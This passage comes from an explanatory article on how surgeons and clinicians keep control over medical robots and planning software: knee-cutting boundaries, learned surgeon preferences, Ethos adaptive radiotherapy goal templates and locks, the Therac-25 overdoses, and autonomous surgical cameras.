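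Ethicon set the dose limits on SEDASYS for every patient, whereas a Mako boundary follows the plan the surgeon approved for the individual patient. The arm therefore restricts her cutting based on her own earlier decision. If she finds the ligaments too tight, she can revise the plan, and the boundary moves with it.

| Stage | ROBODOC or TSolution One | Mako |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Usual implant and alignment | Usual alignment, with Stryker's implants |
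| Plan | Surgeon approves it on a CT model | Surgeon approves it on a CT model |
| Registration | Surgeon touches landmarks on bones fixed to the robot | Surgeon touches landmarks on bones that a camera tracks |
| Cutting | Robot mills the bone | Surgeon moves the saw within a boundary |
| Pause | Surgeon presses a button | Surgeon releases the trigger |
| Movement of the bone | Robot should stop, and the team registers again | Boundary should follow the tracked bone |
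| Change of plan during surgery | Little scope | Surgeon can adjust the plan before cutting |
| Manual work | Team frees the leg and uses ordinary instruments | Surgeon sets the arm aside and uses ordinary instruments |

THINK's newer robot, TMINI, is closer to the systems in the right-hand column. It is a handheld tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. Lee and colleagues graded it at level 2 for autonomy, one level below TSolution One. The record for FDA's *TSolution® One Total Knee Application* (2020) lists a further clearance for TMINI in March 2026.

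### A boundary in the wrong place

The arm calculates *d* from where the software places the bone. Suppose that in the earlier example a registration error places the end of the thigh bone 3 mm deeper in the leg than it really is. The boundary is then also 3 mm too deep. The surgeon cuts the planned 9 mm and then another 3 mm without feeling any resistance, because the calculated *d* reaches zero only at that point. The screen shows the planned 9 mm cut, although she has removed 12 mm of bone.

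An error in angle is less obvious. If the boundary is tilted by 2 degrees, a cut across 70 mm of bone will be about 2.4 mm deeper on one side than the other.

As with Aquablation, a bad plan leads to a bad cut even when the machine works correctly, because the arm resists the surgeon only if she tries to go beyond the cut she chose. The boundary can limit the harm from a slip of the hand. For example, it can keep the saw out of the ligaments behind the knee, provided the plan places them outside the boundary. It cannot be used to check whether the planned cut is good for the patient.

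Australian reports include several errors of this kind. In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, Rowe and Rowe (2026) reviewed 140 reports made to the national regulator up to December 2025. Of the 45 that concerned Mako, nine described cuts beyond the planned limits. In one, the cuts were 1.5 to 3 mm too deep even though the boundary was active. Six others involved errors in registration or setup. In one of these, a scan was assigned to the wrong side of the body, but the team noticed the error before cutting.

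Two more reports described an arm that locked inside the joint, and restarting it did not solve the problem. In another case the cutting burr came off its motor and kept spinning, damaging the thigh bone. The boundary could not have prevented this damage, because it limits where the arm can move the burr, and the burr was no longer attached.

Manufacturers submitted nearly all the reports, and Rowe and Rowe warn against treating the shares as rates. Australia recorded about 28,000 robotic bone and joint procedures in the year to mid-2024, so reported failures seem rare. But hospitals did not have to report such events until March 2026, and the true number may be much higher.

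Other robots in the study had related problems. On ROSA, a robotic arm made by Zimmer Biomet, one cut planned at 9.5 mm measured 13 mm when the surgeon inspected the bone, even though the system had validated the cut during the operation. Measuring the removed piece is a useful check because it does not depend on the cameras or the registration.

NAVIO and CORI, handheld robots from Smith & Nephew, accounted for 33 reports. The software should warn the surgeon when a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, which can lead to a fracture later. Eleven reports described this warning failing. One surgeon made an aggressive cut and had to smooth the bone by hand. The warning is a soft limit, and when it fails, the screen looks the same as it would for a safe plan. The surgeon may then trust the screen more than she would have trusted her own judgement if the software had no such warning.

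Trackers can also come loose after registration. *The Dark Side of Precision*, a 2026 review of 15,004 navigated and robotic knee operations, found 142 complications involving the pins that hold trackers in place. Only five of these were dislodged pins, so the problem is uncommon. But if a pin shifts unnoticed, the software will move the boundary with the tracker even though the bone hasn't moved.

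### Planning software that learns a surgeon's habits

The robot enforces the plan, so it matters who drafts it. Knee-planning software usually proposes a first version, which the surgeon corrects. The simplest way to personalise the software is to store each surgeon's defaults. One surgeon may always want a straight leg, while another may leave a patient slightly bow-legged if they were bow-legged before arthritis. A third may choose the smaller implant whenever a patient falls between two sizes.

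Stored defaults work for habits a surgeon applies to every patient, but less well for habits that vary with the patient, such as correcting a severe deformity only partly. Software can try to learn the varying habits from the surgeon's past corrections.

Lambrechts and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Artificial intelligence based patient-specific preoperative planning algorithm for total knee arthroplasty*. They collected 5,409 plans for operations with patient-specific cutting guides, which are plastic blocks shaped to fit one person's bone. For each patient, they had the manufacturer's default plan and a version corrected by one of 39 surgeons. They trained a separate model for each surgeon to predict the corrected plan from the default.

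| Measure | Manufacturer's default | Learned plan |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections needed, with the default as 100 | 100 | 60.3 |
| Correct size of thigh component | 68.4% | 82.2% |
| Correct size of shin component | 73.1% | 85.0% |

The software removed about two in every five corrections. That could save a busy surgeon a good deal of time, but she would still have to make the rest. In the table, "correct" means the plan matched what the surgeon had approved. The researchers did not measure pain, walking or how long the implants lasted.

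Agreement with a surgeon is also an imperfect target because each surgeon started from the manufacturer's proposal, so a model trained on her final plans treats any setting she didn't check as her preference. The model would learn her bad habits too. The AI software that suggests prostate plans on HYDROS draws on many surgeons, which at least reduces the effect of any one surgeon's mistakes.

It is therefore unclear whether reproducing a habit helps patients, and the results from robots that follow plans accurately give little reason to expect a large benefit. At Liow and colleagues' hospital, no patient had a leg more than 3 degrees off the intended line after robotic surgery, compared with 19.4% after conventional surgery. Function scores did not differ significantly after two years. The robotic surgery group did better on some general measures of quality of life, including vitality. Another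 study cited in the paper found no difference in knee scores after an average of four years.

If removing errors of more than 3 degrees makes so little difference to function, the effects of the smaller adjustments that distinguish one experienced surgeon from another will be hard to detect in a trial. Researchers could test whether these adjustments matter by randomly assigning patients to a surgeon's usual plan or to one based on outcomes, then following them for years. Until then, the main argument for learned preferences is that they save time.

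### Towards robots that choose their own movements

Monogram Technologies, a Texas company, designed a robot that moves the saw itself. FDA cleared its mBôs knee system in March 2025, and Zimmer Biomet completed its purchase of the company that October. Zimmer Biomet described the cleared version as semi-autonomous and expected to sell it with its own implants by early 2027. A fully autonomous version was still in development, and the clearance does not cover a robot that replaces a knee without supervision.

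ROBODOC follows a path that software has worked out in advance, whereas Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, trained a model for a research system to decide each movement as the operation proceeds. They started with Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, and trained it further on recordings of 21 knee replacements that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot. The recordings included the patients' scans, video with depth information, the tracked positions of the bones and tool, and the commands that moved the robot.

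The model receives this kind of information and produces short written commands to move, align or cut. A filter blocks commands that break certain rules, such as an order to cut before the saw is properly aligned. Engineers wrote the filter, which is a hard limit on the model in the sense used for the other machines.

Lu and colleagues tested ArthroCut on a laboratory bench, using a knee prosthesis and artificial bone. No patient has had an operation with it. In each of seven runs, the robot had to make the six cuts that a knee replacement needs, with a tolerance of 1.5 mm between the planned and actual surfaces.

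| Cut | Successful runs out of 7 |
|---|---|
| End of the thigh bone | 7 |
| Front of the thigh bone | 7 |
| Back of the thigh bone | 7 |
| Front bevel | 7 |
| Back bevel | 4 |
| Top of the shin bone | 4 |

The overall success rate of 86% is an average across individual cuts, but a patient needs all six to succeed. Since two of the cuts each failed three times, between one and four of the seven knees had six successful cuts. The paper's text attributes the failures to the two bevelled cuts, although its results show none for the front bevel. The researchers saw a gap beneath the shin component, which supports the results in the table.

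They also tested which information the model needed. With neither the scans nor the live surgical data in the form they had designed, it succeeded 5% of the time. Adding only the scans raised this to 12%, while adding only the live data raised it to 68%. Tracking the bone and tool during the operation mattered far more than the preoperative images, at least for copying these cuts in a controlled setting.

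That makes the system vulnerable to the errors that already affect Mako and ROBODOC. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes stable tracking and calibrated cameras, and that the bench tests involved no blood or soft tissue. The filter checks each command against the robot's state and the plan, so if a tracker had slipped, it could approve a cut that appeared to follow the plan but was in the wrong part of the bone. The experiments did not examine whether a surgeon watching the robot would notice the error in time to stop it.

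## Radiotherapy: ranked goals, daily re-planning and interlocks

Soft organs, unlike bone, change shape between the planning scan and treatment. A course of radiotherapy may take 20 to 30 visits, and a bladder that was full on the planning scan may be half empty on the tenth visit. Conventional radiotherapy delivers the same plan, made from a single scan, at every visit. In online adaptive radiotherapy, software makes a new plan at each visit while the patient lies on the treatment couch.

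Stored preferences matter more in adaptive radiotherapy than with a bone-cutting robot. A knee surgeon applies her preferences once, to a plan she can check before the operation, whereas adaptive software reapplies the clinic's preferences at every visit. On Ethos, the main system described here, staff cannot change those preferences during the session.

### A session on Ethos

The American company Varian released Ethos in 2019. Before treatment starts, a planner makes a reference plan from a CT scan, and a physician approves it. At each visit, a clinician makes four decisions, according to *Clinical Workflow of Cone Beam Computer Tomography-Based Daily Online Adaptive Radiotherapy*.

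1. The machine scans the patient on the couch, and the clinician decides whether the image is good enough.
2. Software outlines the "influencers", organs near the tumour that affect its shape or position. For cervical cancer they are the uterus, rectum and bladder. The clinician corrects and accepts these outlines.
3. Guided by the influencers, the software transfers the outlines of the tumour and the other organs from the planning scan to the new image. The clinician corrects and accepts these too.
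4. The software offers two plans. The scheduled plan is the reference plan recalculated on the day's anatomy. The adapted plan is newly optimised for it. The clinician chooses one.

The adapted plan keeps the original beam angles. According to *CBCT-based online adaptive radiotherapy of the bladder*, the software changes the beam's shape at each angle and the amount of radiation. Staff usually take another scan just before treatment to check that the patient has not moved.

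Ethos comes close to level 3 in Lee and colleagues' scheme because the software generates a plan from a scan and a human selects it.

### Writing preferences as a list of dose goals

A planner sets goals for Ethos in a template, which a clinic can reuse for every patient with the same disease and prescription. Ray, Harms and colleagues (2026) describe these templates in detail in *Best Practice*, drawing on hundreds of cases at several American hospitals. They present their advice as clinical experience that still needs formal testing, and two of the five authors receive fees from Varian.

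The template lists dose goals for the tumour and for nearby organs. The planner gives each goal a priority from 1 (most important) to 4, or marks it "report only". The software shows the result for a "report only" goal but does not try to improve it. *Evaluating CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Pancreatic Cancer Using Synthetic CBCT Data* adds that the order of goals within a priority level also matters.

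A goal can have two values. In Ray and colleagues' example for the spinal canal, the desired maximum is 30 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) and the acceptable maximum is 45 Gy, both measured in the most heavily irradiated 0.03 cm³. They call the higher value a hard limit, but it differs from a hard limit on an infusion pump because they do not describe any software that stops a clinician from treating with a plan that exceeds it.

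Clinics rank their goals differently. At the hospital described in *Unlocking the adaptive advantage*, planners treating breast cancer first minimise the dose to the heart, then to other organs on the same side. For high-dose treatment in the abdomen, Ray and colleagues typically reserve priority 1 for dose limits for the stomach and bowel and put tumour goals in priority 2, because they would rather undertreat part of a tumour than exceed what the bowel can tolerate.

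### Two physicians, one anatomy

The simplest way to obey such a list is strict ranked optimisation, which mathematicians call lexicographic. The software satisfies the first goal as far as possible, then the second without giving up anything on the first, and so on down the list. Let *f*₁(*x*) be the amount by which plan *x* misses the first goal, and *f*₂(*x*) the amount by which it misses the second:

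Step 1: find *m*₁, the smallest possible value of *f*₁(*x*)

Step 2: minimise *f*₂(*x*) among plans with *f*₁(*x*) ≤ *m*₁

A third goal adds another step, with both earlier results held fixed.

Suppose a loop of bowel lies against a tumour that should receive 50 Gy. Let *B* be the dose to the most exposed part of the bowel, which the software can set anywhere from 25 to 43 Gy, and let *T* be the percentage of the tumour that receives the full dose. In this invented case *T* = *B* + 55, so reducing the bowel dose by 1 Gy also reduces tumour coverage by one percentage point.

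Two physicians both want at least 95% target coverage and at most 33 Gy to the bowel, but no plan can meet both goals. The physician who ranks coverage first gets exactly 95%, and the bowel receives 40 Gy. Her colleague, who ranks the bowel limit first, keeps the dose to 33 Gy and gets 88% coverage. Both plans are defensible, because an undertreated edge may let the cancer grow back, while too much radiation can make the bowel bleed or perforate.

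At the next visit the bowel has moved away, and *T* = *B* + 65, up to a maximum of 98. Any bowel dose from 30 to 33 Gy meets both goals, so the order of the goals makes no difference. The physicians' disagreement affects the patient only on days when the anatomy makes it impossible to meet both goals, and they can't predict which days those will be.

### How closely Ethos follows the ranking

Ethos uses the ranking but keeps all the goals active throughout a single optimisation, instead of working through them in strict steps. Cui, Chan and Zheng (2026) found this by comparing Varian's published descriptions in *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy*. In the 2020 description, the software scores each goal and puts more weight on the one with the worst score. In the 2025 description, it adds the scores into a single measure of plan quality, in which higher-priority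 goals count for more. With such a sum, gains on several minor goals could in principle outweigh a small loss on a major one.

A simple weighted formula shows the effect. Suppose the software minimises

*w*₁ × (95 − *T*)² + *w*₂ × (*B* − 33)²

where *w*₁ is the weight on coverage and *w*₂ the weight on the bowel. Ethos's own formulas are more complicated, but this one gives the following plans for the first day's anatomy.

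| Method | Bowel dose | Tumour coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, coverage first | 40.0 Gy | 95.0% |
| Coverage weighted 4 to 1 | 38.6 Gy | 93.6% |
| Equal weights | 36.5 Gy | 91.5% |
| Bowel weighted 4 to 1 | 34.4 Gy | 89.4% |
| Strict ranking, bowel first | 33.0 Gy | 88.0% |

The plan comes closer to strict ranking as the weights move further apart. *Assessing population‐based to personalized planning strategies for head and neck adaptive radiotherapy* reports that the earlier clinical version of Varian's Ethos software treated goals in priorities 1 to 4 as similar in importance, and that Ethos 2.0 widened the difference. The new version accepts templates from the old one, so a clinic that upgrades without revising its templates could get a different compromise from the same list of goals.

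Ethos comes close to strict ranking when a tumour goal and an organ goal conflict where the two structures overlap. The software removes the overlap from the lower-priority structure and optimises only what remains.

The wording of a goal can matter as much as its rank. Ethos often keeps improving a result after it has met the goal, which Ray and colleagues call "meet and beat". In their example, a pancreatic tumour is prescribed 50 Gy, with a top-priority limit on the dose to the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel. A planner could write that the most exposed 0.5 cm³ must receive less than 33 Gy, or that less than 0.5 cm³ may receive more than 33 Gy. A physician would read these as the same rule. With the first wording, however, the software may keep lowering the duodenum's dose far below 33 Gy and leave parts of the tumour with very little, whereas with the second it tries to reduce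 the dose only in tissue receiving more than 33 Gy.

In the hypothetical case, lowering the bowel dose to its minimum of 25 Gy would reduce coverage to 80%, which neither physician asked for.

The software also adds goals automatically. If an organ has no goal for its average dose, Ethos creates one at the bottom of priority 4. It adds others to limit hotspots and avoid needlessly complex beams. The planner cannot edit the structures Ethos creates for this purpose, so each plan contains some of Varian's preferences as well as the clinic's.

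### What staff can change while the patient waits

| Item | Before treatment | During a session |
|---|---|---|
| Dose goals and their order | Planner writes them | Locked |
| Beam angles | Planner chooses them | Locked |
| Scaling of the whole plan to reach a set dose | Planner chooses the rule | Locked |
| List of organs and targets | Planner sets it | Nothing can be added |
| Outlines of the tumour and organs | Staff draw and check them | Staff can edit them |
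| Margins calculated from those outlines | Planner writes the formula | Software recalculates them |
| Choice of plan | Physician approves the reference plan | Clinician picks scheduled or adapted |

Locking the goals prevents a clinician under time pressure from relaxing the limit on the bowel because the new plan looks disappointing, and it ensures that every visit follows the policy the physician approved. However, the policy may no longer suit the patient. Ray and colleagues warn that as a tumour shrinks over several weeks, the adapted plan may meet every goal and still give nearby organs more radiation than necessary, because the planner chose the goals for the original anatomy.

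Some systems lock less. Staff using Elekta's Unity, which combines a radiotherapy machine with an MRI scanner, can choose from six methods of adapting a plan to suit that day's treatment. Some methods keep the old beam shapes, and others replace them entirely.

Staff using Ethos cannot edit the software's outline of the body, even when they can see an error in it. In Ray and colleagues' experience, the outline occasionally missed the board supporting the patient or wet gauze laid on the skin, which can make the dose calculation wrong. The solution is to find such problems before the clinic starts treating patients and to use different materials.

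If the adapted plan breaks a limit the clinic considers non-negotiable, Ray and colleagues give staff three options. Staff can treat with the scheduled plan, if it is acceptable; cancel the session, change the goals and start again; or redraw the outlines, making the organ slightly larger or the tumour slightly smaller, so that the software moves the dose away from the organ.

Redrawing the outline bypasses the lock, much as Aquablation surgeons compress the prostate to cut beyond the jet's normal depth. It may well be the best choice for a patient who has already been lying still for half an hour. But the outline then no longer shows where the organ is, and anyone who later adds up the organ's dose from the record could get the wrong total. For later visits, Ray and colleagues suggest adding a structure with no anatomical meaning, which staff can draw wherever they want less dose. This is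 better because it gives staff some control without falsifying the anatomy.

They also advise clinics to decide before the first visit when staff should use the adapted plan, use the scheduled plan or restart. Daily re-planning lets a clinic irradiate a thinner margin around the tumour, but if staff fall back on a scheduled plan with the same thin margin, the radiation could miss a tumour that has moved. Ray and colleagues therefore describe a way to give the scheduled plan the ordinary, wider margin.

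### Who has to be in the room

*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* describes a hospital where a radiation oncologist, a medical physicist and radiation therapists all attend treatment. The oncologist reviews the outlines and chooses the plan, the physicist checks the dose, and the therapists position the patient and run the machine. Repeating this 20 or 30 times per patient takes a lot of staff time.

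The same hospital examined, in theory, an arrangement that needed fewer staff. The full team would attend the first visit and brief two therapists, who would run the later visits alone but could call a physicist or oncologist. The therapists would approve the outlines and the plan in place of the physician, but the goals would still be the ones the physician had approved.

The best evidence for therapist-led sessions comes from Unity. Cui and colleagues report on a study by Westerhoff and colleagues that covered 4,942 treatments of 645 patients at one hospital. Therapist-led sessions did not take significantly longer, but session length does not show whether the outlines used were accurate.

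The main argument for delegation on Ethos is that the outlines need little correction. In *Varian ethos online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, Byrne, Archibald‐Heeren and colleagues found that 92% of influencer outlines and 91% of target outlines needed minor edits or none. Kalinauskaite and colleagues, in another prostate study in Cui and colleagues' review, followed 34 patients through 613 treatments. When the software used five influencers, staff corrected the target in 11% of treatments, compared with 51 to 61% under other workflows.

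These results are encouraging for one cancer, although Varian had ties to both groups. They don't show whether a therapist working alone would recognise the one outline in ten that needs correcting. That skill is especially important on Ethos, because the outlines are the main thing staff can change.

### How often staff choose the new plan, and how long it takes

Byrne and colleagues' team chose the adapted plan in 95% of treatments, about half of them simulated. According to Cui and colleagues, the adapted plan met more of the listed goals than the scheduled plan in only 78% of treatments. In at least 17% of treatments, then, the team chose the adapted plan although it did not meet more goals. They may have had good reasons, such as a better result on the most important goal. Habit could also play a part, since clinicians who expect the new plan to be better may compare the two less carefully.

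Cui and colleagues found that, across published studies, adapted plans often improve tumour coverage but benefit healthy organs less consistently. Evidence that patients live longer or have fewer side effects is limited.

Ray and colleagues report that patients spend 20 to 100 minutes on the couch. The times in Cui and colleagues' review are not directly comparable because the individual studies measured different parts of the session.

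| System and treatment | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethos, prostate, simulated sessions | Mean 19 minutes | Outlining and re-planning |
| Ethos, prostate | Median 24 minutes | Time in the treatment room |
| Unity, prostate, plan moved to match the patient's position | Mean 15 minutes | Whole treatment |
| Unity, prostate, plan remade on new outlines | Mean 39 minutes | Whole treatment |
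| MRIdian, another MRI-guided system, several sites | Median 45 minutes | Whole treatment |

While staff correct outlines, the bladder fills and gas moves through the bowel. An extra five minutes spent perfecting an outline may therefore leave the plan less accurate by the time the beam comes on. On Ethos, staff can shift the couch after the final scan, but they can't change the outlines or re-optimise without restarting the session. Ray and colleagues advise making only edits that affect the dose.

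### Checks that staff cannot pass

Physicists can check a conventional plan before treatment by delivering it to a test object and measuring the dose. They can't do this with a plan made minutes ago for a patient already on the couch, so clinics use a second program to calculate the dose separately. At the hospital in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, the physicist runs this calculation before the plan goes to the machine.

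*Do we need patient‐specific QA for adaptively generated plans?* lists the checking program, Mobius3D-Adapt, as a Varian product too. It calculates the dose independently of the planning software, but the same company makes both. Recalculating the dose also cannot show whether the outlines are right. If staff have mistaken a loop of bowel for tumour, both programs can still calculate exactly the same dose to it.

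Ethos also runs its own checks and withholds any adapted plan that fails them. A plan can fail if the patient is too far out of position for the beam to reach the target, or if someone has accidentally drawn a speck of tumour outside the treatment field. The software would then have to scale up the whole plan beyond a system-wide threshold.

The last group of checks consists of interlocks, devices that prevent an action unless a condition holds. Radiotherapy machines generally stop the beam if someone opens the treatment-room door or when a monitor measures the set dose, with a second monitor as backup.

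| Check | What happens if it fails | Can staff at the console continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Dose goal | The screen marks the goal as missed | Yes, if the clinician accepts the plan |
| Second dose calculation | The physicist investigates | Depends on the clinic's rules |
| Ethos's own plan checks | The software withholds the adapted plan | Only by correcting the problem or using the scheduled plan |
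| Door or dose monitor | The beam stops | No |

Nobody who treats patients can override the interlocks, though service engineers can bypass some of them for maintenance. A physician may decide that a patient needs more dose to the bowel, but there is no good clinical reason to run the beam with the treatment room door open.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 accidents showed the danger of replacing physical interlocks with software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, this radiotherapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together the history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

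The machine could treat with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam. In X-ray mode the electron current was about 100 times stronger, because a metal target and a filter absorbed much of the energy before it reached the patient. Using the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron position would be extremely dangerous.

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

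The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and she finished the correction within that time. One part of the program read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part had already loaded the X-ray settings and did not detect the change, and nothing in the software compared the turntable position with the loaded settings.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's instructions did not explain. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine had only paused, so the operator pressed "P" for "proceed", as she had often done before, and the beam came on again. It struck the patient as he was getting up to find help. The video link to the room was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

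The patient should have received 1.8 Gy. Later simulations suggested he received 165 to 250 Gy, concentrated on about one square centimetre. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who also died.

AECL's engineers had told the hospital after the first accident that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. AECL could not reproduce it until he told its engineers how fast to type.

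### Errors that one key could dismiss

The "P" key worked like a soft limit, but the operator had no useful information for deciding whether to press it. She could press it up to five times before the machine required a full reset. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator pressed it four times while the screen displayed "no dose". AECL later estimated that the patient had received 130 to 170 Gy.

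Operators had learned that these messages were usually harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Frequent infusion pump alerts carry a similar risk, although they at least show the limit.

After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment instead of pausing it. AECL reduced the permitted retries from five to three. The Texas accidents happened before the regulator had enforced its request.

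The operators' preferences had also weakened a safeguard. Originally they had to type the settings at the console, and the computer compared these with the settings they had made by hand in the treatment room. They complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the values by pressing return. Treatment became quicker, but when operators copied the values, the comparison could no longer reveal a mistake in the settings made by hand.

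### Removing the hardware interlocks

The strongest evidence that physical interlocks would have helped comes from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, whose software had the same editing fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, because they edited the settings in unusual ways. The fault was only a nuisance because separate circuits kept the beam off when the settings did not match. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

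Correcting the editing fault was not enough, because the software had another fault. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, may have received 80 to 100 Gy instead of the intended 0.86 Gy. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose.

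AECL's final plan for correcting the machine, issued in July 1987, changed both the hardware and the operator's powers.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Many dose faults only paused treatment, and "P" resumed it | Every dose fault ended treatment, and the operator had to re-enter all the settings |
| Software alone checked the turntable | A separate sensor showed its position, and the beam could not start in a wrong one |
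| Software stopped the beam after three high readings, about 0.3 seconds | Software and a separate circuit each stopped it after one high pulse |
| Codes such as "Malfunction 54" | Messages that explained the fault |

With these changes, the operator could no longer decide to continue after a dose fault, even when it was a false alarm and a patient was waiting. That was right, because the Therac-25 operator sat outside a shielded room and depended on a display that could be badly wrong. A nurse who confirms a pump alert, unlike the operator, can look at the patient and the drug.

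American hospitals did not have to report such accidents until Congress required it in 1990, and staff at several clinics had investigated injuries without knowing about earlier ones. Leveson and Turner wrote that the FDA had also extended its guidelines to cover software.

Staff using Ethos do not type the beam's settings at the console, as Therac-25 operators did. They edit outlines, and according to Ray and colleagues even a small edit triggers a new optimisation, so the plan should always match the latest outlines. Software provides this protection, however, and Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that engineers in several industries, including medical devices, still often replaced hardware interlocks with software or put the remaining ones under software control.

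## Gallbladder surgery: learned camera preferences, spoken corrections and stored surgeon profiles

A radiotherapy clinic can write most of its preferences as numbers, such as a maximum dose to the bowel, but a surgeon working on soft tissue would find this harder. She may want the camera close while she dissects and further back while she places a clip, but may never have put either distance into words. Researchers and inventors have proposed letting software infer her preferences from her behaviour, having her correct the robot aloud while it works, or loading a stored profile of how she operates.

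Much of this research uses gallbladder removal, an operation that American surgeons perform more than 750,000 times a year. The surgeon works through small incisions and watches video from a camera on a thin rod. She clears the tissue around two tubes, the cystic duct (which carries bile) and the cystic artery, closes each with clips and cuts it. Then she frees the gallbladder from the liver. The main bile duct runs close by, and cutting it by mistake can cause serious, lasting harm.

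### How a camera robot learns a preferred view

In an ordinary operation an assistant holds the camera, and the picture shakes or drifts when the assistant gets tired. Commercial camera-holding robots keep the picture steady, but the surgeon usually has to steer them with a pedal or head movements. An autonomous robot moves the camera itself.

The simplest way to automate the camera is with a fixed rule, such as keeping the instrument tips near the centre of the picture. This applies the engineers' idea of a good view to every surgeon. To adapt the view to one surgeon, the software needs a record of her preferences, which her own camera movements can supply.

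Suppose, as a simplified example, that the software stores a single number, the preferred distance *p* between the camera and the tissue. Whenever the surgeon moves the camera to a different distance *x*, the software shifts *p* part of the way towards it:

*p*(new) = *p*(old) + *a* × (*x* − *p*(old))

The constant *a* sets how fast the software learns. With *a* = 0.2, a starting distance of 80 mm and a surgeon who always moves the camera to 60 mm, the stored preference changes as follows.

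| Corrections so far | Stored distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 mm |
| 1 | 76.0 mm |
| 2 | 72.8 mm |
| 5 | 66.6 mm |
| 10 | 62.1 mm |

Real systems learn many quantities at once, often by training a neural network on recordings of people operating. The difficulty is the same, because a correction shows what the surgeon did but not why. She may have moved the camera closer because she likes a close view, or because this patient was bleeding. Some newer systems therefore recognise the stage of the operation and choose a view to suit it.

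### What the camera studies measured

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70% concerned the camera. Matching the robot's actions to the surgeon's preferences came up as a challenge in 20 of the 32.

| What guided the camera | Where researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument positions | Tissue outside the body | Similar operating time, but instruments out of view for less of it |
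| Stage of the task | Artificial model | Task 24.67% faster, with 10 participants |
| Surgeon's gestures | Artificial model | Lower workload and less motion sickness |
| Prediction of where the surgeon would look | Simulation | Over 91% accuracy in predicting surgical actions |

The closest test of learned preferences was a study by Wagner and colleagues, whose system adapted to individual surgeons. Surgeons rated its camera work more highly after it had adapted. As with the learned knee plans, a closer match with the surgeon's preferences does not show that patients did better.

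None of the 32 evaluations involved living patients. Researchers used artificial models in 62% of them and split the rest evenly between simulations and tissue outside the body. The results are reasonable evidence that these cameras make the work easier, particularly for less experienced surgeons, who gained more in one study. They provide little evidence about safety. A preference for a close view could reduce safety if it leaves a second instrument or the main bile duct outside the picture.

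Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, tested an autonomous camera during kidney removals in living pigs, from start to finish. Their software recognises the phase of the operation and what each instrument is doing to which tissue. A model built from eye-tracking recordings then estimates where the surgeon is looking. Finally, the software uses a network of explicit rules, which the researchers derived from expert assistants, to select how to move the camera.

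The autonomous camera that Gao and colleagues tested gave a steadier view with better visual content than human assistants did. They also tried it on simulated gallbladder surgery. In kidney surgery, it identified the phase correctly 93.9% of the time, but in an earlier test it recognised only 74% of idle periods. When blood or smoke covered the lens, it sometimes behaved as if the operation were continuing. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter because nothing critical happens in an idle period. That may be optimistic, since a surgeon who suddenly cannot see needs the camera to behave predictably.

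### The operation in Santiago

At Clínica Las Condes in Santiago, Chile, Ricardo Funke removed a patient's gallbladder with Levita Magnetics' MARS, a robot whose camera followed the operation on its own. MARS also uses magnets to reduce the number of incisions. The surgeon can switch the autonomous camera on or off, according to *AI in the OR*, an Xtalks interview with Levita's founder, Alberto Rodriguez-Navarro.

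That switch is a simple override that lets the surgeon return to controlling the camera herself if she dislikes the view, with nothing irreversible having happened to the patient. This makes camera control a sensible first task to automate.

The evidence from Santiago is thin. Rodriguez-Navarro said that surgeons found operations smoother and less distracting, but he has a financial interest, and at the time of the interview the company had not yet measured operating time or complications. MARS passed 1,000 clinical cases earlier in 2025, before it had the autonomous camera, so those cases are not evidence for the camera. According to the interview, the camera function was still in development, was awaiting regulatory clearance and had not been sold commercially anywhere.

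### Telling the camera to stop

Surgeons can also direct a camera by voice. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026), an operator speaks an instruction, software transcribes it, and a model trained on demonstrations moves the camera. The researchers tested each of six instructions ten times.

| Instruction | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Focus | 10 |
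| Overview | 10 |
| Stop | 10 |
| Search for the instrument tip | 8 |
| Follow the instrument tip | 8 |
| Level the horizon | 5 |

Half the attempts to level the horizon failed, partly because the image didn't clearly show which way was up. The model also used only the current frame, so it had no record of where it had already searched.

"Stop" worked all ten times, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31% (95% confidence interval). More importantly, the learned model carried out the stop along with every other command. A stop that depends on correct transcription and interpretation can fail for the same reasons as the movement it is supposed to end. A robot that takes spoken commands therefore also needs a stop button, like the one a surgeon has when using a ROBODOC.

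### SRT-H: one model plans in words, another moves

SRT-H, a research system from Johns Hopkins University and its partners, clips and cuts the two tubes by itself. It runs on a research version of the da Vinci. Kim, Chen and colleagues described the system in *SRT-H* (*Science Robotics*, July 2025).

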